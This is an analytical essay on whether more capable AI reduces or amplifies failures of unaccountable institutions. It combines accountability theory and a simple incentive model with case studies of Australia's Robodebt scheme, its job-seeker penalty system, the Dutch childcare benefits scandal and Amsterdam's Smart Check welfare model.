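# Does more capable AI reduce or amplify the failures of unaccountable institutions?

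## The question, three answers and a simple model

Welfare agencies, insurers, police forces, armies and technology companies make decisions about people who often have little say in them. Some of those decisions are wrong, and people can lose money, medical care, liberty or life as a result. The consequences for the institution vary a great deal. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee can expect a lawsuit, but an agency that bills a poor household for a nonexistent debt may simply collect the money.

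Institutions of all these sorts are now acquiring artificial intelligence (AI), software that sorts claims, matches faces, reads files and increasingly carries out whole tasks without a person at each step. American federal agencies alone listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A capability gain is a technical improvement that makes decisions cheaper, faster or more accurate, or makes new kinds of decision possible. People who study government and technology disagree about what capability gains do to institutions that already escape the consequences of their errors. Some think that better tools leave the failures in place, because the institution's reasons for failing have not changed. Others expect the tools to shift power to whoever controls them. A more hopeful group expects cheap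 information and oversight to correct failures that have lasted for decades.

### What accountability consists of

Politicians praise accountability so freely that the word has lost much of its meaning. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens called it "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" and proposed a narrow definition that researchers could check cases against. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency or an official, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

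Scholars had argued over whether the last part belongs in the definition, and Bovens insisted that it does. A sanction has to be possible, though the forum need not impose one. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation, and they can come from someone other than the forum. In many countries, for example, an ombudsman cannot punish anybody but can expose an agency's conduct to a parliament that can. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because an agency can publish all its data without anyone having the job of reading it. Public consultation is not enough either, because it happens before the decision and does not oblige anyone to justify the result afterwards.

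Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from their king in 1215, is an old example that has all three parts. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if he gave none, the twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might", which meant with soldiers. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses this example and argues that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." It applies the same test to AI systems and the companies behind them and finds that users can seldom question them and almost never sanction them.

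Accountability is a relation in which an institution must explain its decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. An unaccountable institution is a public or private body that faces few or no consequences when its decisions wrongly harm people. Very few bodies fit that description for everything they do. Bovens identifies at least five types of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), each with its own standards and need for information. Auditors examine spending, courts examine legality, and medical tribunals examine whether doctors met the standards of their profession. A welfare agency may therefore be penalized in its yearly audit for overpaying people, but face no comparable penalty for underpaying people who never complain. A police force may lose a court case over an unlawful search that found drugs, while a thousand unlawful searches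 that found nothing never reach a judge. It therefore makes more sense to ask how accountable such a body is for a particular kind of decision than whether it is accountable in general.

Bovens describes a further difficulty, the "problem of many hands". So many people work on a policy before it takes effect that an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what. With software, the contributors also include the vendor's engineers and whoever chose the data.

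Much of the literature describes accountability in terms of principals and agents. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have other aims. Voters delegate to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials, and each answers to whoever delegated to them. But Bovens points out that many forums are not principals. A court, for example, never delegated anything to the agency it judges. This matters here because the people an agency harms are seldom its principals in any practical sense. A minister who gains perfect control over officials has solved a principal-agent problem, but the wrongly billed household may be no better off, and may be worse off if the minister wanted the bills sent.

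### Honest mistakes and failures that pay

Institutions fail for different reasons, and better information fixes only some of those failures. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) call waste "active" when the decision maker benefits from it, as with a bribe, and "passive" when nobody in the office gains, as when a buyer does not know the going price. They studied purchases of standardised goods by Italian public bodies, using a policy experiment around a national procurement agency to distinguish the two kinds of waste. They found that some bodies paid systematically more than others for equivalent goods, and traced most of the variation to passive waste.

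That is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve government with better tools, because most of the difference in prices benefited nobody inside the office who would defend it. But the overpayments also varied with how the body was governed, so ignorance was probably not the whole cause; some bodies had more reason than others to take care. The Italian figures also concern overpayments, which drain the purchasing office's own budget. A welfare agency that overbills, or an insurer that refuses a valid claim, gains money from the error, and the figures don't show that such errors are rare.

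An honest mistake is one that the institution would correct if it knew about it, at least if the correction took little money or effort. A failure that benefits the institution is one it has reason to keep. The difference lies in what the institution does after it learns of the error, so it is hard for outsiders to see while everyone involved can still plead ignorance. Many errors, probably more than in either clear category, fall into a grey area where no official intended them and no official looks for them, because both the search and its findings would cost money.

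### Three views

According to the fixed-incentives view, better tools serve whatever aims an institution already has, so they cannot repair its governance. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan calls this the "law of amplification", meaning that technology's effect "is to amplify underlying human forces" (University of Michigan School of Information, *AI in arts and entertainment*, 2023).

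*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives a version closer to public administration, observing that many troubling outcomes occur when systems "operate exactly as designed". Santoro imagines a city that buys a single platform to run traffic, energy, sanitation and policing. Over time, investment drifts towards districts that already perform well. Police patrol where past incidents cluster and record more incidents there because more officers are present, which justifies further patrols. No single decision looks like a mistake. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from political ones, where officials never openly decided how to weigh fairness against efficiency. Technicians can fix bad calibration, but a person who reviews the system's outputs cannot fix the political errors, because the priorities were set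 at the design stage. Santoro calls faith in that reviewer the "oversight fallacy".

If this view is right, the sophistication of the tool should matter little. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic to raise false debts against welfare recipients, would be unsurprising. Insurers, police forces and armies would use similar software for whatever their budgets and superiors reward, and a court ruling or a new penalty would change their conduct more than an upgrade would. An institution that stopped making profitable errors because it had a better tool, without new outside pressure, would be evidence against the view.

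In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) reject the premise that AI is a neutral tool for doing what leaders would have done anyway. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press, including those that work tolerably well today. They argue that AI erodes expertise, because staff who hand over a task stop practising it and teaching it to their successors. They also argue that it cuts short the arguments in which members of an institution notice that a rule has gone wrong, and separates colleagues who used to learn from one another. Hartzog and Silbey give the hypothetical example of a taxpayer who contests a $100,000 tax notice and learns that a new AI system found the debt, that the government does not know exactly how, and that officials assume the system is free of bias and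 arithmetical error. In Bovens's terms, the government cannot explain the decision, so nobody has an explanation by which to judge it.

Hartzog and Silbey write that short-term political and financial pressures bring out the worst in these systems, so incentives still matter in their account. But they think that even a well-governed institution cannot buy the tool safely, while the fixed-incentives view holds that it can. They argue from how the systems work and from examples, and do not compare institutions before and after adoption, so the word "destroys" is stronger than their evidence supports. Paul Horwitz, reviewing the article for *Jotwell* (April 2026), relays an objection from Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, who asks what AI is being compared to. The article describes institutions as they are supposed to function. Many people with a legal problem have no lawyer, and their alternative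 to flawed AI help is no help.

Hartzog and Silbey's worry about lost human checks leads to the power-shift view, which holds that capability gains move power to whoever controls AI systems and away from those who could check them. The controller of an AI system is the person or body that decides what it is used for and who may inspect it. Some people hope for this shift. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's orders lose fidelity at each layer of management, and that executives will soon tell millions of AI agents to jump and hear them ask "how high?" Ball linked this prospect to the theory that the US president should hold all executive power. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier have argued that highly capable AI could replace much of a bureaucracy and strengthen its hierarchy, and they accept that citizens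 might lose some freedom as a result. In the most extreme version of the power-shift view, a ruler no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

Two critics, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, relay these statements in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026). They treat AI as a "social technology", one that reorganises relations among people, as markets and bureaucracies do. All such technologies work by discarding information. Farrell and Shalizi call a price or a census category a "coarse-graining", a simplified summary that makes a complicated world manageable. Whoever defines the categories, or learns to exploit them, gains at someone else's expense. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants graded grain so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain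 to raise the mixture to a more expensive grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical.

The grain story fits the power-shift view, except that power went to the people in the middle who understood the grades, and not necessarily to anyone at the top. Farrell and Shalizi expect something similar with AI. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic statistics, and the officials have learned to manipulate them. If leaders switch to reports written by language models, officials will manipulate the documents the models read. Bureaucracies also have to trade off goals that can't be measured on a common scale, and carrying out orders faster does not settle what the orders should be. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracy equipped with language models will prove "less amenable to control than critics fear and proponents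 hope", though they grant that central officials might still gain power. Since this is a bet, it is only a reason to look at each case.

Where the power-shift view holds, we should expect the people affected to be less able to refuse, inspect or contest than they were before the system arrived. The fixed-incentives view requires no such loss. The power-shift view also implies that accuracy can increase harm, since a police force that suppresses protest does more harm with a system that identifies protesters correctly. On this view, disputes between an AI company and a government should turn on who can switch the system off or look inside it, whatever either side's intentions.

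The repair view is that more capable AI reduces institutional failures by improving information and making oversight and appeal easier. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford who also advises Meta, argues for an ambitious version in *Building Political Superintelligence*. He compares AI to the printing press, arguing that it makes intelligence widely available, as the press did for information. By "political superintelligence" he means tools that help voters, politicians and public bodies understand the facts and the trade-offs of each choice, challenge the powerful and get things done. His plan has three layers. In the first, AI would inform voters and governments. In the second, it would represent citizens through software delegates that watch council meetings, track what officials do between elections, file paperwork and claim benefits people haven't claimed. The third consists of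 rules that govern the AI itself. Research by Snyder and Strömberg on American newspapers lends support to the first layer, finding that more intensive coverage produced better-informed voters and harder-working legislators.

The evidence for the other two layers is thinner, and much of it comes from Hall's own experiments, whose failures were instructive. AI agents changed their stated political values after long stretches of repetitive work. Small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal reversed an AI adviser's recommendation. A group of agents told to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done. Hall regards these as design problems. Ownership looks least like a design problem, because a citizen who asks an AI delegate to file a complaint against the company that runs the delegate cannot be sure whose interests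 it will serve. Hall also concedes that companies have weak incentives to bind themselves and that no amount of intelligence can resolve a conflict of values.

Caputo makes a narrower case about American administrative law. Government needs experts to manage complicated technology, but the more expert it becomes, the less courts, Congress and the public can follow what it does. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Lawyers have responded with procedure, which has also become hard to follow. To change one number, the air-quality standard for fine particles, the environmental agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. AI could let a judge's staff question an enormous record directly and find the assumption on which a conclusion depends. Today they mostly confirm that the paperwork exists. Caputo would require agencies to keep a dossier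 on each AI system used in a decision, covering its purpose, testing and versions. A change to the system large enough to amend the rule it applies would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard.

Caputo calls the aim "scrutability" and says it is a precondition for accountability, not accountability itself. The proposal strengthens explanation and judgment, but relies largely on courts that already have power over the agency to impose consequences. It therefore offers much less to somebody facing an institution that no court reviews. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives a reason to doubt that oversight will keep pace even where it exists, because automated decisions can multiply with almost no extra effort while each serious review takes a person's attention. The article proposes asking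 which means of explanation, appeal and correction would grow with a system if its use grew a hundredfold.

If the repair view is right, errors caused by ignorance should become less common. Cheap help with appeals should let people get more decisions overturned, and after a while institutions should make fewer wrong decisions because they expect to lose appeals. The gains should be largest where a court, auditor or regulator had real powers and lacked only time or knowledge.

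### A model of one agency

An example with invented numbers helps show where the views differ. Suppose an agency sends people demands for money. Each claim it collects brings in G = 1,000, and each claim costs c to process. If a claim is wrong, the person contests it and gets it overturned with probability q, the chance of successful challenge. If that happens, the agency loses the 1,000 and also pays F = 500 in penalties and costs.

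Take a claim that the agency knows to be wrong. With probability 1 − q it collects G anyway, and with probability q it pays F; it bears the processing cost either way. Sending the claim therefore pays whenever

(1 − q)G − qF > c.

Moving q to one side gives the chance of challenge that is just enough to deter the agency:

q = (G − c) / (G + F).

When an official has to work through each file by hand, c might be 600, which makes the deterrent chance 400/1,500, or about 27%. If software cuts c to 20, the deterrent chance rises to 980/1,500, or about 65%, even though the law, the penalty and the agency's motives haven't changed. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of getting a wrong claim overturned. The agency would lose 50 on average by sending that claim at the old cost, but would gain 530 at the new one. The high cost had been protecting people from wrong claims, although nobody designed it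 to.

A legislature could respond by raising the penalty, F. It would have to rise from 500 to 2,675 to bring the deterrent chance back to 27% at the lower cost. If the agency only has to cancel the claim when it loses, F is zero and the deterrent chance is 98%.

Now suppose that 20% of claims are wrong, that c is 20, and that somebody offers the agency a perfect detector, which identifies every wrong claim before it goes out. Assume also that people pay correct claims in full. For every 1,000 claims:

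| | q = 0.8 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's average return on a wrong claim | −220 | +905 |
| Wrong claims sent without the detector | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong claims sent with the detector | 0 | 200 |
| Most the agency would pay for the detector, per claim checked | 44 | 0 |

Without the detector, the agency sends every claim in both columns, because correct claims earn enough to cover the losses on wrong ones. With it, the agency drops all 200 wrong claims if it is challenged often, and none if it is almost never challenged. The bottom row covers cases that fall between honest mistakes and profitable failures. An agency with q = 0.05 has no financial reason to buy the detector, so its officials may never learn which claims are wrong and can truthfully say they don't know.

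More capable AI affects the outcome in three ways. The first is through cost, which works as described above and also changes who gets checked. For example, a tool might catch 90% of people who owe money and wrongly flag 5% of those who don't (false positives). If officials can afford to check only 1,000 people they already suspect, half of whom owe money, they get 450 correct flags and 25 false positives. Once checking is nearly free, they may run the same tool over 100,000 claimants, of whom 1% owe money, and get 900 correct flags and 4,950 false positives. The tool is just as accurate, but the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is in the population searched, has fallen from 50% to 1%.

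The second channel is accuracy, and its effect depends on what the agency becomes accurate about. Suppose three-quarters of people have a 90% chance of overturning a wrong claim and the rest have a 10% chance. The average is 70%, above the deterrent level, so an agency that can detect errors but knows only the average drops every wrong claim. If another tool predicts who will fight back, the agency can resume sending wrong claims to the quarter who won't and make 830 on each.

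The third channel is q, the chance that someone contests a wrong claim and wins. If one person in ten contests and half of those succeed, q is 5%. Even if every appeal succeeded, q would rise only to 10%. If AI help led nine people in ten to contest and nine in ten of those to win, q would be 81%, and the perfect detector would become worth buying. But more capable AI can also lower q. An unexplained decision is harder to contest, and Stanford Law School gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that lets a company handle more complaints while fewer customers reach anyone with authority to fix the problem.

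In this model, the three views differ mostly on what happens to q. On the fixed-incentives view, q stays roughly at the level set by law and politics, and accuracy helps only where q was already high. On the power-shift view, q falls as the controller gains strength. On the repair view, q rises because contesting becomes easier.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats each challenge as separate, but automated errors often share one cause, so a single test case can overturn thousands of claims. Making errors in bulk can therefore be riskier for the institution than the model suggests. The model also measures everything in money, which suits debts and insurance better than arrests or air strikes, where the person harmed may be unable to appeal. Finally, it omits capability gains that make entirely new kinds of decisions possible.

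The model also leaves out officials' ethics. Many people will not send a bill they know to be false, however much it earns. Hartzog and Silbey cite whistleblowers who risk their jobs and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not passing on a warning of American missiles that turned out to be a system error. An agency staffed by such people would drop known errors even at q = 0.05. Replacing them with software removes that restraint, and the lower c does not reflect the loss.

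The model also omits reputation, which is hard to include in F because an agency may suffer no damage for years and then face a newspaper story. The largest omission is politics. The model takes as given how much an agency gains from each claim, what it pays when it loses and whether an appeal costs the claimant money. These are political decisions. Ministers set savings targets, and legislatures choose whether to write penalties. A government that wanted fewer wrong claims could change any of these terms without buying software.

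## Australia's Robodebt: false debts from simple arithmetic

Between 2015 and 2020 the Australian government demanded money back from several hundred thousand people who had received welfare benefits. Many of them owed nothing. The scheme's central calculation divided a year's income by 26. Journalists named the scheme Robodebt, but it used no machine learning. Before the first letter went out, government lawyers had warned that this method might be unlawful, yet the demands continued for more than four years.

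Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while Social Services handled policy and legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account of their conduct.

### How a debt arose

Human Services had been comparing its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. The comparison turned up roughly 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff had time to investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They read the file, spoke to the person and used legal powers to get pay records from employers. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they seldom averaged anyone's income, and when they did, the person had usually agreed to it.

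Robodebt took most of the staff out of this process. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), describes the new steps:

1. Human Services took the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office for a whole year.
2. Software spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. For each fortnight, the software compared the average with the income the person had declared at the time.
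4. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person could not prove it, or did not reply, the department demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The employer correctly reports A$26,000 to the tax office. The software divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including the 13 for which the person truthfully declared none.

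The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and that people can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, a person who owes nothing would appear to have been overpaid A$5,850 of the A$6,500 they received. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435.

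Averaging works for people whose pay never changes, but people on benefits often have casual jobs or move in and out of work, which is why Australian law based the benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The software often averaged over the employment dates that employers had entered. Correct dates would have spared the person in the example, but employers' dates did not always match the time a person had worked, and even correct dates did not help someone whose shifts varied from week to week.

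The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to individuals, who had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep the evidence, as the Royal Commission observed in passages collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If they didn't pay, Human Services could withhold part of their current benefit, take their tax refund, send debt collectors paid on commission, or stop them leaving the country. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

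By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Its staff had previously investigated about that many cases in a year.

### What officials knew

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch, whose staff were under pressure to review more cases. In June 2014 they assured their managers that the law already allowed averaging, citing a section that permits it only in specific circumstances. The two officials most involved were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage they were wrong, so it could have been an honest mistake.

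According to the Attorney-General's Department, lawyers at Social Services advised late in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. The same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of the averaged amounts were different. The department therefore had evidence that its method hardly ever produced the right amount, although the 95% includes small discrepancies and does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

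In January 2015 Social Services put its objections in writing. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, responded by removing every reference to averaging, and to the need for new legislation, from a draft brief for the minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister. But the version Morrison signed in February did state that the law would have to change. The proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

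A pilot later in 2015 should have stopped the scheme. Human Services tried to contact 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Because the department used averaging for people who did not respond, the Royal Commission reasoned that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably wrong. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but Withnell told them it would not go to her.

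The government wanted to save money, and budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion over the life of the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept quiet, because Morrison wanted it to go ahead and the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging. Campbell called the failure to correct the document an oversight. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned supervisors in early 2016 that the process missed information needed to calculate a debt properly, and wrote to Campbell directly a year later, but neither warning led to any change.

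### Losing in private

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which set aside a number of debts based on income averaging in 2016 and 2017. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed but did not change the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that individual appeals could have no effect on a failure of that size.

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told Human Services to recalculate the sum from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, and it did not appeal this ruling or the similar ones that followed, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department kept averaging everyone else's income, reasoning that other tribunal members had ruled differently.

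It could do this because hardly anyone knew about the ruling. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that first-tier hearings were private, with only the applicant present, and that the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal would have moved the argument to a public second tier. In 2018 Social Services dropped the one appeal that might have done so, after a government lawyer noted that it would expose the question of legality. By accepting each defeat, Human Services avoided a test case that could have undone all the averaged debts at once.

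Carney ruled against the scheme five times. ABC News (2023) reported that in September 2017, the month of his fifth ruling, Cabinet refused to renew his tribunal post. The timing does not prove a connection. Carney told ABC News that the scheme might have caught "only a few hundred people" if the department had acted on his rulings.

Other outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, withheld the 2014 legal advice. When the department finally handed it over, it also supplied new advice, written by a lawyer under pressure, and falsely claimed that Human Services had since adjusted the process. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurances, and both departments then quoted the resulting report in the scheme's defence. Campbell also stopped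 the consultancy PwC from delivering a critical report that was nearly finished. In 2018 Social Services commissioned advice from an outside law firm, received an unwelcome draft, and paid the invoice without having the advice finalised.

### The end of the scheme and the bill

The scheme ended only after two recipients challenged their debts in a public court. A woman named Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019, and Deanna Amato did the same in June. The government's lawyers advised in March that Masterton had good prospects of winning. Human Services still tried to prevent a ruling on averaging in both cases, and did not get the Solicitor-General's opinion until September. He also found against the practice. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, and that month it also accepted court orders in Amato's favour.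 It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

A class action followed, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day set for trial. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, according to the Royal Commission's figures in the extracts from Self Employed Australia, and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

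The Royal Commission calculated that the scheme saved A$406 million, less than a tenth of the target, and cost A$971 million to build, run and unwind. The government as a whole therefore lost A$565 million, not counting the 2025 settlement. But the false debts brought in money for long enough to help officials and ministers whose success depended on each year's savings, and taxpayers covered the loss later.

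The consequences for individuals have been modest. In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the service's code of conduct. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate, according to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"*. It later reversed that decision, and in March 2026 it reported that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people, including Campbell and Morrison. Nobody will be prosecuted on its findings, because the most important admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

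Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* reports that Morrison welcomed the result, saying that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. The Royal Commission had earlier found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal problem had vanished from the proposal. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can neglect an obvious question without being corrupt.

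### Would accurate data have prevented it?

There is a good case that software with better data would have prevented the false debts. Human Services knew people's annual earnings but needed their earnings for each fortnight. Australian employers now send wage records to the tax office every payday through Single Touch Payroll, and an interim arrangement for sharing the data with the welfare agency began in July 2019. With those records, software would count A$2,000 in each of the 13 working fortnights in the example and nothing in the rest, and would find no debt. Recipients would not have to find old payslips, so the 60% who did not respond would not be harmed. The officials who proposed averaging seem to have believed that it was legal, and they would presumably have used payroll data if they had had it, leaving their superiors with nothing to hide from the Ombudsman.

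The falling cost of accuracy also supports this argument. In 2015, an employee had to spend hours on a file to calculate a debt correctly, while guessing cost almost nothing. Payroll records make the correct calculation nearly free too, which removes the main practical excuse for guessing.

Human Services had an accurate method and chose to stop using it. Its staff had been getting pay records from employers for years, and Carney ordered the department to do that in March 2017. Officials also had evidence about the method they preferred, including the 95% comparison, the pilot and the legal advice, and they responded by rewriting briefs and withholding documents.

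An accurate system would also have found much less money. Staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each of the first years covered. In a passage that Self Employed Australia reproduces, the Royal Commission thought these files had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. The remaining files were less likely to contain real debts. If payroll data had existed in 2015, an honest forecast based on it would have fallen far short of A$4.8 billion. The proposal might then have been rejected in the budget process, which would have prevented the harm, or officials under the same pressure might have looked for another way to reach that figure.

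For the years when Robodebt ran, the sceptical argument fits the evidence better. The department could have paid for greater accuracy but chose not to, and it changed its method only after it faced defeat in court. Even then, according to Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, the minister Stuart Robert wanted to "double down" and find other data for identifying debts. Better data arrived once the law had ruled out the worse kind, roughly as the fixed-incentives view predicts. Payroll records make this error much less likely to recur, but they may bring legal problems of their own. The Royal Commission recommended that the government check whether its current data exchanges with the tax office are lawful at every stage.

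### The job-seeker system

The next failure involved penalties, not arithmetic. Australians on unemployment payments must attend appointments and look for work, and private companies under government contract record whether they do. A set of rules and software called the Targeted Compliance Framework turns recorded lapses into penalties, up to the loss of the whole payment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs the framework with Services Australia, formerly Human Services.

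In April 2022 a new law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment, but the departments did not change the software to match. Information Age reported in *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* that the system still cancelled a payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and that officers did not consider whether it should. The Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings and restore trust* (2025) counts at least 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments through automated errors after the department announced a pause.

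The numbers are far smaller than Robodebt's, but each person lost an income. Better data would not have helped them. Even when the record of a missed appointment was accurate, the cancellation could be unlawful, because the law required a judgment that nobody was making.

The Royal Commission does not seem to have settled the matter, since the unlawful cancellations, which had begun before it opened, continued for a year after it reported. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear path to review, publication of the underlying rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. The government's formal response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

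Officials did behave better once they acknowledged the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) reports that employment department staff briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024, nine days before the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), an advocacy group, raised its own concerns. In 2017 their counterparts had hidden legal advice from the same office. The department also hired Deloitte to examine the system and suspended further parts of it in March 2025.

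A second Ombudsman report, in December 2025, examined the private companies. According to ACOSS (2025), which had lodged the original complaint, the companies were failing to record people's circumstances properly, which led to wrongful suspensions and cancellations. The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it. In March 2026, the Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free* (2026) cited another Ombudsman finding, that Services Australia and Social Services had failed to comply with social security law for six years. The Greens are a rival party attacking the government, and their statement gives little detail. But the employment department itself does not claim to have finished the repairs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* page lists a 4 August 2026 update on its "work to return the Targeted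 Compliance Framework to lawful administration".

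## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a city that stopped

The Netherlands had its own benefits scandal during the Robodebt years, and it brought down the government. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and told them to repay the money. Amsterdam later built a system called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city tried it on real applicants, could not rule out that it discriminated, and cancelled it.

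### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim back part of their childcare costs from the state. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model that the tax authority used to estimate how likely each claim was to be inaccurate. Nationality was one of the model's inputs.

Officials also chose targets without the model. A special team formed in 2013 investigated whole childcare agencies, often assuming that 80% of an agency's clients were fraudsters. The tax authority had no evidence for that assumption. In April 2014 officials classed 317 clients of one agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters. Almost all of them held two nationalities, and visits to sixteen of the agency's childminders had found no fraud.

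The repayment rule caused much of the harm. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,800 and the parent owed €1,200. If the parent paid only €1,000, the tax authority could demand the whole €10,800 back, not just the missing €200. A missing signature or an unreported change in income could have the same result. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, debts sometimes reached six figures. Debtors could normally pay what they could afford for two years and then stop, unless officials had labelled them as acting with intent or gross negligence.

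A more accurate model would not have protected parents from this rule. About 8,000 of them got into trouble over small mistakes, and software that found every missing signature would have left more parents with ruinous debts.

Appeals rarely succeeded either, because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed with the tax authority for years that the law required full repayment. The benefits act of 2005 had no hardship clause. In October 2019 the court reversed its position, ruling that officials did have the power to consider whether a demand was proportionate.

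In 2010, members of parliament asked the government to recover money from fraudulent agencies and spare parents who had used them in good faith. The minister replied that the law did not allow it. In 2013, parliament demanded stricter checks after a television report about a gang that helped Bulgarian migrants collect Dutch benefits. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of the Eindhoven parents, and one of the authority's lawyers warned that the authority was acting wrongly, but the policy continued. Journalists brought the affair to wide attention in 2018, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election.

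### What Amsterdam built

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the English text of an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Caseworkers screened every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon people to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

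The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of cases. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and prevent up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

Smart Check took over only the initial screening. It scored each application for "investigation worthiness", and those scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee there checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third, from a different department, decided on the benefit.

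The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs, such as postal codes, that can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so an official can see how much a person's assets, for example, raised the score.

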